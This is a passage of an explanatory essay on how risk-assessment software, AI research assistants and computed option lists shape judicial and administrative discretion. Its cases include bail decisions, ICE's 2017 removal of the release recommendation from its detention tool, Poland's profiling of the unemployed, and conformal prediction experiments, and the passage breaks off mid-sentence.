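# How automated tools shape the options open to judges and officials, and what human judgment remains

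## Discretion, and the tools that act before it is used

Legal discretion is the freedom to choose among the outcomes that the law permits in a case. Judges use it when they set bail, pass sentence or divide property, and officials use it when they grant a visa, detain a migrant or waive the repayment of a benefit. A statute usually sets the limits and names some considerations, and a person decides within them. That person once worked from a paper file, a colleague's memorandum and the parties' arguments. Software now does part of the preparation. It scores defendants, searches case law, summarises files, fills a screen with choices and sometimes proposes one of them. The judge or official keeps final authority, the formal power to make and sign the decision, but how much real choice remains by then depends partly on what the software did first.

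Suppose the police have arrested someone for burglary, and a judge at a bail hearing must decide what happens to the defendant until trial. The law allows five orders: release on a promise to return, supervised release (regular contact with a pretrial officer), electronic monitoring, money bail, or detention. Before the hearing starts, a tool has processed the case.

### What the law leaves open

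The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in "The Model of Rules" (1967), compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut. It exists only as the space inside a ring of restrictions, so one always has to ask which standards form the ring and who set them. Dworkin also thought lawyers used the word in different senses. An official has discretion in a weak sense when the standards require judgment and can't be applied mechanically, as when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick the five most experienced men for a patrol and experience is hard to rank. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when no one can reverse the official's decision. An official has discretion in the strong sense when the authority's standards do not control the point, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men.

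A sergeant with strong discretion can still be criticized. If he picks five men out of spite, he has chosen badly by standards other than the lieutenant's. An official whose decision is final does not necessarily have strong discretion. Lecture notes on Dworkin from MIT OpenCourseWare trace the confusion between the two to the legal realists, American scholars of the early twentieth century who stressed how much judges choose. On Dworkin's account, they mistook finality for infallibility. The federal Bail Reform Act calls for judgment without granting strong discretion. It requires a judge who imposes conditions of release to choose the least restrictive ones that will reasonably assure the defendant's return and the safety of others. The judge cannot apply "reasonably assure" mechanically but is still bound by it, and a higher court can review the result.

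H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher whose theory Dworkin was attacking, argued that rules leave room for choice because they consist of general words. His example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or roller skates count. Further rules of interpretation cannot settle every such doubt, because they consist of general words too. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. In unclear cases, whoever applies the rule has to judge whether the new case resembles the plain one closely enough in the respects that matter, and so make a "choice between open alternatives".

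Hart thought that lawmakers should not even want to eliminate this discretion. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The makers of the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. A rule rigid enough to decide the toy car case anyway does so "in advance, but also in the dark". Brian Bix accordingly reads Hart, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, as making mainly a policy argument about how judges should apply rules, and only secondarily a point about words.

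That reading makes the argument easier to apply to software. A program's list of outcomes is also a set of general categories that somebody fixed before the case arrived, and even a precisely worded list can prejudge a case nobody foresaw. Hart's qualification also applies to software, because a rule made in advance prejudges very little where one feature, such as killing, nearly always outweighs the rest.

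A choice between open alternatives need not be arbitrary. In *Discretion*, written in 1956 and published in 2013, H. L. A. Hart placed discretion between whim and the application of a determinate rule. Geoffrey Shaw stresses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that for Hart a decision counts as discretion only if it rests on reasons. Goran Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, distinguishes two main types of discretion: express discretion, which the law grants openly, and tacit discretion, which a judge exercises while interpreting a rule. Discretion in bail decisions is mostly express.

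Dworkin argued that judges lack strong discretion even in hard cases, because legal principles still bind them when the rules don't settle the case. Hart held that the law sometimes contains no single right answer. If a tool hides one of the five bail orders, it matters on either view, because the tool has made part of the judge's choice if Hart is right and may have hidden the correct answer if Dworkin is right.

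Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, was more concerned with the injustice discretion can cause than with what discretion is. His *Discretionary Justice* (1969) examines its use outside the courts, by police, prosecutors, parole boards and the immigration service. The criminologist Harold Pepinsky, in *Better Living Through Police Discretion* (1984), quotes the book's definition to attack it. Under that definition, an officer has discretion whenever the "effective limits on his power" leave a choice among courses of action or inaction. The word "effective" means that any limit that works in practice counts, whether or not it is law, so a computer screen can limit discretion just as a statute can.

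Davis wanted agencies to abolish needless discretion and to confine, structure and check what remained. Confining means keeping the power within set boundaries, mainly by making rules. Structuring means controlling how an officer uses the power within those boundaries, for which Davis relied mostly on openness. Checking means supervision and review by someone else. Davis did not want to maximize any of these. Frank Remington, reviewing the book in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, pictured a scale from the rule of law to total discretion, with an optimum point for every governmental decision.

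In a less friendly review for the *Michigan Law Review*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) objected that Davis never explained how to find the optimum and had no before-and-after evidence that confining discretion reduces injustice. Reiss also suspected that rules create arbitrary discretion, and that officials can easily defeat openness, for instance by moving the real business of a hearing into the judge's chambers. These objections are fair, and they apply equally to anyone who now expects software to confine discretion.

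Software can perform all of Davis's functions. A menu of outcomes confines discretion, a template that requires reasons structures it, and a log lets a supervisor check it. Davis was already thinking about computers. In 1969 they did most of the work on old-age claims at the Social Security Administration, which Davis thought a model of efficiency. The rule-making Davis admired was a public procedure, but an agency can shorten a menu in a routine update that the people affected may never hear about.

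### Lawful, offered and considered options

Davis's "effective limits" can differ from the limits that the law sets, so it helps to have separate names for the options within each. The lawful options are the outcomes that the law allows the decision-maker to choose in a given case; the bail judge has five. The offered options are the outcomes that a tool displays, permits or can recommend. The considered options are those the judge weighs before choosing.

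The options that the law allows, that a tool displays, and that a judge considers can all differ. A judge may consider supervised release even though the screen omits it, or not consider money bail even though the screen lists it. A badly maintained tool may list an order that the legislature has abolished. Whether a judge has discretion depends only on the lawful options, but how the judge uses it depends on the options the judge considers, and a tool can change those without any change in the law.

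Long before the present software, officials considered only some of the options the law allowed them. In a study published in 1976, Pepinsky observed patrol officers who were confident that filing an offence report was largely up to them. They had little formal guidance, but in practice they followed the dispatcher's wording. When the dispatcher named an offence ("check a burglary") and the complainant confirmed that some offence had occurred, the officers filed a report ninety per cent of the time. When the dispatcher named none ("check a break-in"), they filed only four reports in more than two hundred calls.

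Dispatchers may have named offences in the clearer cases, which would explain part of the difference, although officers failed to report unnamed offences even when complainants alleged one. Pepinsky's conclusion that discretion is only the variation in decisions that an observer cannot explain goes too far. It implies that ten judges who each weighed all five bail orders and chose release for good reasons exercised no discretion. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that people can sincerely say they chose freely even when a word they received earlier predicts their decision.

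Judges do not weigh everything when they work without a tool, either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This does not prove that judges reason in the same steps, but it does bear on whether a tool narrows their options. The fair comparison is with the same judge handling the same workload without the tool, not with an ideal judge who considers every lawful order in every case.

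### Four ways to reach a bail decision early

A tool could act on the burglary case in at least four ways:

- It could remove an option by dropping electronic monitoring from its list while the statute still permits it, a change that can alter outcomes even though the judge keeps the power to order monitoring.
- It could select the facts by putting two missed court dates at the top of a summary and leaving out the hospital record that explains one of them.
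- It could frame the choice by reporting a 20 per cent chance that the defendant will miss court, where it might have reported an 80 per cent chance that the defendant will attend.
- It could recommend an outcome by printing "detention" beside a score.

Only removal shortens the list of options. Selection, framing and recommendation can leave all five orders on the screen and still affect which ones the judge takes seriously, so an auditor who just counts the options will miss the influence of these other three.

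### Risk scores and generated text

Risk assessment tools, the older of the two kinds of software that matter most here, score how likely a person is to, for example, miss court or be arrested again. They often make a recommendation too. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the tool's prediction as *f(X)*, where *X* is the person's recorded characteristics, such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's own prediction as *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is case-specific facts that the tool has no record of, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The judge then makes the decision and may consider factors other than risk.

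Most of these tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. The weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Equivant, which owns the commercial tool COMPAS, publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one crime-risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

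The calculation produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a label. Whether a 35 per cent chance of rearrest is "high risk" is a question of values. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who would go on to offend, but also mislabels more of those who would not.

The label also does not determine which of the five orders fits. A defendant likely to forget a court date may need only a reminder, while one likely to flee may need monitoring or detention, and a single score for missing court can cover both. Courts often use a local table that pairs scores with suggested conditions, and whoever writes that table decides which orders the tool can recommend.

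These tools predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. On that measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the tool ranks everyone who goes on to fail above everyone who does not. So far, the scores have had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions.

A generative AI assistant responds to a judge's request with text. It can search, summarise, analyse or draft, and it runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to generate text. Some assistants are part of legal research services, such as Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, CoCounsel (from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters) and Lexis+ AI. Others, such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, are for the general public. The bail judge could ask for a one-paragraph summary of the defendant's record,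 appellate decisions on electronic monitoring, or a draft order.

An auditor can list every possible output of a points-based risk tool before the first hearing, but cannot do so for an AI assistant, whose answers can change with the wording of the question. The assistant will therefore influence judges mainly through the material it selects and how it describes the choice, although it will usually also give a recommendation to a judge who asks what to order.

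Courts have begun to limit these uses. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee of the New York courts holds that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. The courts' interim policy also treats general-purpose assistants as unsuitable for legal research and writing, because they may invent citations. Drafting is easiest to separate from judgment when the judge has already decided on an order, because a draft produced before then already contains an outcome.

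### How far federal judges use AI assistants

The most reliable figures on judges' use of such assistants come from a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges, with the same proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges as in the full group. They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 per cent) replied.

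More than 60 per cent of the judges who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, while 38.4 per cent had never used any. Only 22.4 per cent used a tool weekly or daily, and Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* puts daily users at 5 per cent. More judges had used Westlaw's AI research features, which are built for lawyers, than ChatGPT (38.4 per cent against 28.6 per cent).

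Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0 per cent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 per cent. Only 4.5 per cent reported using AI to inform decisions, and 1.8 per cent (two judges) to make them. Using AI for research can also affect rulings. A judge who asks an assistant for the leading cases on electronic monitoring would tick "conduct legal research", but the answer affects which authorities that judge reads before ruling. The questionnaire covered only the use of AI, so it cannot show whether AI changed the outcome of any case.

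Several respondents were aware of the problem. One lets clerks research with AI but insists that the judge and clerks make the decision and write the opinion themselves. Another called AI "a tool, but not a rudder". A judge who was very concerned about the technology could still imagine asking it for alternative legal conclusions after chambers had reached an answer, which would bring other options back into consideration. Practice also varies between chambers. A third of judges permit or encourage their staff to use AI, 20.4 per cent formally prohibit it, 17.6 per cent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1 per cent have no official policy.

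The sample is small. On a question that splits judges evenly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply or that judges wary of disclosing their use were less likely to. Only six appeals judges answered. Magistrate judges, who conduct most federal bail hearings, sent 32 replies, which gives a margin of nearly 17 points for that group. Seven of the 32 used a tool weekly or daily.

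Jaitley and colleagues also chose not to define AI, which made the answers inconsistent. In reply to a later question, 51 per cent said they do not use AI in their work, but only 38.4 per cent had answered "never" for every listed tool. The study did not cover state judges, who decide most American bail cases, and the tools have changed rapidly in the year since.

The figures for staff are even less reliable, because judges had to answer on their behalf and some did not know. They reported AI-assisted legal research by others in chambers at a rate of 39.8 per cent, higher than their own, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to have missed such use than to have imagined it. A judge can receive the results of an AI search without opening the tool. One respondent uses no AI but has a spouse who does and who passes on the research findings.

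## Removing an option from the tool

Option removal is a change that stops a tool from offering or recommending an outcome that is still lawful. Suppose the court's software drops electronic monitoring from its list of orders for the burglary defendant. The removal is hard if the software doesn't register orders that are not on the list, so that a judge who wants monitoring has to work around it. The removal is soft if the judge can still order monitoring through an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, for instance by choosing "other" and typing a reason.

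A soft removal can have a significant effect even though it takes no formal power away from anyone. The best evidence for this comes from American immigration detention.

### How the detention tool worked

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport, it must decide whether to detain them while their cases proceed. The law requires detention for some, such as people with certain criminal convictions. For the others, as federal judge Alvin Hellerstein explained in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (May 2020), ICE may detain the person, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or grant "conditional parole", which requires no bond. An officer may release a person who convinces the officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings. A detained person can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but may spend weeks or months in jail before getting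 a real chance to do so.

Since 2013, ICE officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to decide whether to detain someone. Koulish and Evans (2020) describe the steps in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. The tool combines criminal records with answers from an intake interview, and rates the person low, medium or high for danger to the public and for risk of flight. It then makes a recommendation based on the two ratings. The officer either agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

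The tool's first version could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor with no recommendation. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), the Obama administration had hoped the tool would nudge officers towards leniency. In February 2015, still under Obama, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped it from recommending release, which left only "detain" or "supervisor to determine". Both removals were soft, because the statute had not changed on either date and officers could still order release or set a bond.

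### What happened after 5 June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the second removal with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and shortly after an abrupt change. Caseloads and political pressure drift from month to month, but they should be much the same just before and just after a single date, so a sudden change in decisions at that date probably has a cause that began then. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent.

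The override figures help explain why. Before the change, Hausman reports, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Of 100 people the old version would have recommended for release, for example, officers might have detained 60 and released 40. Under the new version, most of the same 100 would arrive with a recommendation to detain. If officers judged each person afresh, they would still release about 40, and overrides of detention recommendations would rise sharply. The actual increase was slight. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

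Hausman can't attribute the whole fall to the missing recommendation, because ICE changed other things on the same day. The new version referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and scored flight risk differently, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. The lawyers who later sued ICE claimed, in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, that the 2017 version rated even longstanding residents as high risks. The estimate is best read as the combined effect of these changes, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

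The referrals may matter a good deal. Koulish and Evans analysed records of ICE's New York office that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained from the agency. They report yearly totals of how often the tool recommended each lenient outcome for people whose detention was not mandatory, and how often the office chose that outcome.

| Year | Tool recommended bond | Bond set | Tool recommended release | Released | Final decisions |
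|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,341 | 1,112 | 61 | 960 | 5,159 |
| 2014 | 580 | 559 | 292 | 1,025 | 3,920 |
| 2015 | 26 | 45 | 80 | 116 | 1,926 |
| 2016 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 84 | 1,532 |
| 2017 | 0 | 4 | 148 | 73 | 2,994 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 3,295 |

In 2014 the office released 1,025 people, but the tool had recommended release for only 292. At least 733 of the releases came from cases in which the tool had recommended something else or referred the case to a supervisor. If officers elsewhere also released many people after a referral, cutting referrals by two-thirds could have lowered releases even if the tool could still recommend release.

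Bond looks like the clearest case of option removal in these records. The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, and one office went from setting 559 bonds in 2014 to setting one in 2016. But releases without bond also collapsed, from 26 per cent of decisions in 2014 to 6 per cent in 2015, even though the tool could still recommend them. Something other than a missing option was clearly strong enough to change decisions on this scale. ICE had rewritten the scoring in the same month, so that a recent date of entry counted heavily as flight risk, and it had new enforcement priorities. Still, bond disappeared almost completely, while releases without bond fell to a low level and stayed there.

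### Which came first, the software or the officers' wishes

Officers were already overriding the tool more often before ICE edited it. Koulish and Evans found that in New York, officers and supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of recommendations for people who posed a low risk to public safety in February 2017, and almost 40 per cent in May. In February the new administration had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. The totals for 2017 fit this account. The tool recommended release 148 times, all or nearly all before June, and the office released 73 people in the whole year. The override rate fell as soon as the tool stopped recommending release, because officers who favoured detention then had few recommendations to disagree with.

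The pattern predates the Trump administration. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, covering 19 versions of the tool. Officers dissented more often from low-risk ratings than from high-risk ones, and the Obama administration repeatedly reweighted, added and deleted items to reduce dissent. Dissent also rose while the software stayed the same, from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent in the run-up to the 2016 election.

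ICE judged the tool partly by how often officers overrode it. An agency that uses this measure has a reason to delete any recommendation its staff dislike, whether or not it was right. Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers trained the algorithm rather than the reverse.

That conclusion is persuasive about where the change came from, but the change still had an effect of its own. A gradual rise in dissent over the spring cannot easily explain the sudden drop in releases that Hausman found at 5 June. Officers also did not all want the same thing. Even in May 2017, most recommendations for low-risk people went through without an override. Deleting the release recommendation brought the officers who still followed it into line with those who did not, without ICE having to announce a rule. Outsiders learned of the edit only when Reuters reported it in 2018. The scoring method became public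 through litigation over government records, which *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first to use.

### The Velesaca litigation

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders brought a class action against ICE in federal court in Manhattan, with a detainee, Jose Velesaca, as a plaintiff. They alleged that ICE's New York office had been detaining almost everyone without bond since mid-2017 under an unannounced policy, and that the edited tool was part of it. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017 the office released about 16 per cent of people and set bond for another 13 per cent. From then until September 2019 it released under 2 per cent and set bond in four of 6,901 cases.

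ICE denied that the policy existed. A senior New York official declared that officers still reviewed every case individually, and that most people were not released because most had criminal histories. In fiscal year 2019, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved a conviction or a pending charge. But that does not easily explain the fall in releases among people whom ICE's own tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. The office had released or set bond for about 47 per cent of them before the change, and about 4 per cent afterwards.

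These before-and-after figures helped to show that a policy existed, but they exaggerate the change in June 2017 because the earlier period includes the lenient years 2013 and 2014. By 2016, on Koulish and Evans's figures, the office was detaining 61 per cent of the lowest-risk group without bond. That share rose to 86 per cent in 2017 and 96 per cent in 2018. The increase after 2016 is still large, but much of the overall rise came before the release option was removed.

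Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs on 31 March 2020. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he found a clear and substantial likelihood that they could prove the policy existed, and ICE conceded that such a policy would be unlawful, at least without public notice and comment. The injunction barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. ICE appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

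The case ended in a settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), in which ICE admitted no wrongdoing. For three years, its New York officers were to decide each case individually, complete a worksheet noting their main considerations, and attend training. The settlement did not restore the release recommendation, and it expressly left ICE free to alter the tool. Instead, officers were to receive an instruction that the tool might not recommend release or bond alone, and that they should remember that "these options are always available on a case-by-case basis".

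The office still rarely used the options after the instruction. Newsday reported that it released 0.8 per cent of people and set bond for 0.4 per cent between March 2022 and February 2025. Hellerstein held that ICE was violating the settlement and that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that ICE had to negotiate a compliance plan and the court would extend monitoring by a day for every day of non-compliance.

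A paragraph of training material may be too weak to offset a screen that recommends detention in case after case. Or the screen may have stopped mattering by then, because officers and supervisors knew what the office wanted and would have detained people whatever the tool recommended. The New York figures can't show which explanation is right, because nobody tried restoring the removed recommendation. But they are evidence against the idea that an agency can repair a soft removal just by reminding staff of the powers they still have.

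### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

Poland used a stricter system between 2014 and 2019. A 2014 law required local labour offices to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and software scored how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz described the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. People in the first profile, whom the system treated as nearly ready for work, mainly got job offers. People in the second could get most kinds of support, such as training and work placements. The third profile was for those furthest from work, who could get only a few special programmes, which some offices did not run.

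A clerk who thought a woman in the third profile needed an ordinary training course could not simply give her one. The law tied each kind of help to a profile, so the computed score changed which options were lawful in her case, not only which ones the screen displayed. The clerk could change her profile, but early ministry figures cited in the Panoptykon report show that clerks did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170. The report linked the low rate to lack of time, worry about what supervisors would think, and a belief that the computer was objective.

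The low rate of changes could mean that clerks mostly agreed with the profiles. It also would not include cases where a clerk got the desired profile by recording an interview answer differently. Even so, a right of correction that clerks use once in 170 cases is a weak safeguard when the profile decides so much.

Parliament repealed the system in 2019 for other reasons. Poland's commissioner for human rights had challenged it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the legislature, not a minister by regulation, had to specify what personal data the profiling used. The state audit office had also criticised profiling as ineffective. The Tribunal objected to the legal basis for the data, so its ruling did not decide how much choice clerks should have had.

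### The power to set the agenda

Political scientists have a standard model of what someone gains by controlling the options, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An agency proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that is already set. Voters will accept any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback, so an agency that knows their preferences can propose the level it likes best among those they would accept.

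Put this on a scale of severity from 0 to 10. A judge prefers 3 and dislikes outcomes more the further they lie from 3 in either direction. Write *x* for the proposal and *q* for the result of refusing it. The judge accepts when

|*x* − 3| ≤ |*q* − 3|.

The proposer's power comes from the judge having a bad fallback. Suppose the judge wants 3 and refusing yields 9. The judge will then accept anything from 0 to 9, so a proposer who wants 8 can propose 8 and get it. The judge has chosen freely and correctly, since 8 is better than 9, but the outcome is still five points from what the judge wanted. If refusing yields 4 instead, the judge accepts only proposals between 2 and 4, and the same proposer can get no more than 4.

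This model applies when a tool makes an option impossible to choose. If a court's system will register only severe orders and the judge cannot leave the case undecided, whoever wrote the list of available orders has the proposer's power. The model also applies to a Polish clerk who accepts the assigned profile and chooses from the help allowed under it. The proposer in these cases is the agency or legislature that sets up the tool, because the software has no preferences of its own.

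The model does not fit cases where the decision-maker may override the tool, since a judge who can order 3 will ignore a proposal of 8. Taken literally, it implies that a soft removal has no effect, but ICE's releases halved. One repair is to assume that the judge dislikes overriding the tool as much as *c* points of unwanted severity. The judge then overrides only if the proposal is more than *c* points away from 3, so a proposer who wants severity can get 3 + *c*, as long as that is no more than the proposer's own target. The proposer gets 4 if *c* is 1, and if *c* is 5 gets 8, as if overrides were forbidden. A soft removal can therefore work like a hard one when overriding is burdensome enough. For an ICE officer, the burdens included writing out reasons and a growing chance that a supervisor would reverse the decision.

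The repaired model still assumes that the judge always has 3 in mind. It doesn't cover an officer who, after two years of seeing only "detain" and "supervisor to determine", no longer thinks of release. In the terms used earlier, the model includes offered options but not considered ones. Hausman's data can't separate the two mechanisms, because an officer who never thought of release and one who thought of it and gave up leave the same record.

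### Whether the power to override kept discretion intact

Someone defending the 2017 edit could argue that officers kept their discretion because they could still override the tool. This argument depends on several premises, some weaker than others.

A tool that never recommends release hides a lawful option only if the law still allows release. It did for the people in these cases. The statute still permitted release, and the settlement said so explicitly. That condition may not hold for other groups. In 2025 the government adopted a new reading of immigration law under which many people already living in the country are not eligible for bond. A federal appeals court rejected that reading, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether the government may detain tens of thousands of people without bond hearings, as reported in CBS News'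 *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). If the government wins, release will no longer be lawful for those people, and a tool that never recommends it for them will not be hiding a lawful option.

The argument also requires that officers could bring about release. They could enter a decision to release, and the New York office released 51 people in 2018 with no release recommendation from the tool. But a supervisor made the final decision, and supervisors were overruling releases more often than before. The agency as a whole kept the full choice, but individual officers could, in effect, only propose release.

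Officers also needed to consider release, and the evidence on whether they did is indirect. No one watched them decide or asked what they had weighed. One would expect the nearly flat override rate if many officers had stopped considering release, but also if they had considered it and seen no point in trying. The parties to the settlement evidently thought officers might need to be told that they could consider release. ICE's witness swore that officers still considered each person's circumstances. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that 310 of the 322 lowest-risk people were detained without bond.

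The last premise is that a person who may lawfully choose an outcome, and can enter it, has lost nothing that matters. This is true of discretion itself if discretion means the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, as it does here. The defender is therefore right that the edit left discretion in place, at least for the agency. But the settlement obliged ICE to make an individual decision about each person, and employing someone who could have made that decision does not meet the obligation. A detainee whom an officer would have released in May and detained in June has also lost something, whatever powers the officer kept.

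Judges might not respond to a soft removal as ICE's officers did. The officers answer to supervisors and almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, whereas judges in criminal courts depart fairly often from such recommendations. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain this. Immigration judges, a rough comparison from inside the same system, released on bond about 40 per cent of the people whose detention they reviewed, according to the complaint in Velesaca. But they held hearings weeks later, often with a lawyer present and with more evidence, so independence alone doesn't explain the difference.

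Evidence from criminal courts is mixed. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, so they could compare outcomes before and after the change, much as Hausman did. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent and release on bonds that require no money rose by 6.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. If judges return to their old habits that quickly, removing a recommendation might affect them only briefly. However, Hausman cites work by Albright in which changed recommendations led to large changes in criminal bail decisions.

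Neither study is about removing an option. The Texas county gave its judges a new tool, and a judge who tires of new advice may behave quite differently from one who loses an option in a familiar tool. A soft removal would probably influence independent judges less than it influenced ICE's officers, because nobody reverses a judge for disagreeing with the software and a judge's career does not usually depend on agreeing with it. Independence would help much less against a hard removal, because a judge whose system will not register an order for electronic monitoring needs a clerk who will accept a paper one.

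## When a shorter list of options improves decisions

ICE removed the release recommendation from its tool for all cases at once. A tool can also shorten the list separately for each case, keeping only the answers that best fit the facts. In several experiments, people who had to choose from such a list made fewer mistakes than people who could choose any answer. This was hard removal, since participants could not choose an answer that wasn't on the list. These experiments are the strongest argument for letting software narrow a decision.

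A tool that recommends a single answer helps only if the person using it knows when to trust it, and nobody had found a reliable way to ensure that. To avoid this problem, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* that people must choose from a list of options, called a prediction set. They then don't need to know when to trust the tool. The researchers tested the idea only in simulations, and added in a footnote that experts might still need to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

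Even without a tool, judges consider only a few of the lawful options, and a computed list might be a better selection than the one they make by habit. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor with little time for each patient, who may consider whichever conditions turned up in recent cases.

### How the system computes the list

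The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. Suppose the task is to name the object in a blurred photograph from 16 possible answers. The system works in four steps.

1. A classifier, a program trained to sort photographs, gives each possible answer *y* for photograph *x* a number *f*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1. The system turns this into a score, *s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*), so that a poor fit gets a high score.
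2. The designer collects calibration data, which are photographs that the classifier did not train on and whose right answers people already know. For each one, the system computes the score of the right answer. Say there are 99.
3. The designer chooses an error rate α, here 5 per cent. With *m* calibration photographs, the threshold is the score in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. Here that is the 95th of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.80.
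4. For a new photograph, the system lists every answer with a score of 0.80 or less. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.45, "cat" 0.30 and "bear" 0.15, the list is "dog" and "cat". If it gives "elephant" 0.97, the list is just "elephant".

The chance that the right answer is on the list is called coverage, and it satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1),

as long as no two calibration scores are equal. In the example, it lies between 95 and 96 per cent. The reason is simple. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 95 of those places put it on the list. Nothing in this argument requires a good classifier. A poor one just produces longer lists.

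The guarantee holds only on average across cases. A system could include the right answer 98 per cent of the time for nine photographs in ten and only 68 per cent of the time for the rest, and still reach 95 per cent overall. Hullman and colleagues complain that some applied researchers wrongly describe it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. The guarantee can also fail if new cases differ systematically from the calibration data.

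### The trade-off between omissions and easier choices

When people must choose from the list, an omitted answer means a certain mistake. The accuracy of person and system together is therefore

coverage × accuracy when the right answer is on the list.

Suppose a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. With a tool whose lists include the right answer 95 per cent of the time (its coverage), the person picks that answer 92 per cent of the time when it is listed. The person using the tool is then right 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4 per cent of the time. If the designer shortens the lists so that coverage falls to 85 per cent, and the person's accuracy on the easier choice rises to 93 per cent, the result is 0.85 × 0.93 = 79.05 per cent, which is worse than the person alone. At 93 per cent accuracy, coverage would have to exceed about 86 per cent for the tool to help.

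Raising α shortens the lists and makes the choice easier, but it also increases the share of cases in which the correct option is missing from the list, so nobody can choose it. The best setting depends on how much people's choices improve when the list gets shorter, which a designer can only learn by watching people use the lists.

### Forced and optional choice

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports the main experiment with real people. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a cat, a truck or an oven. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier 84.8 per cent. In the strict version of the system, participants had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also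 press "Other" and give an answer that was not on the list.

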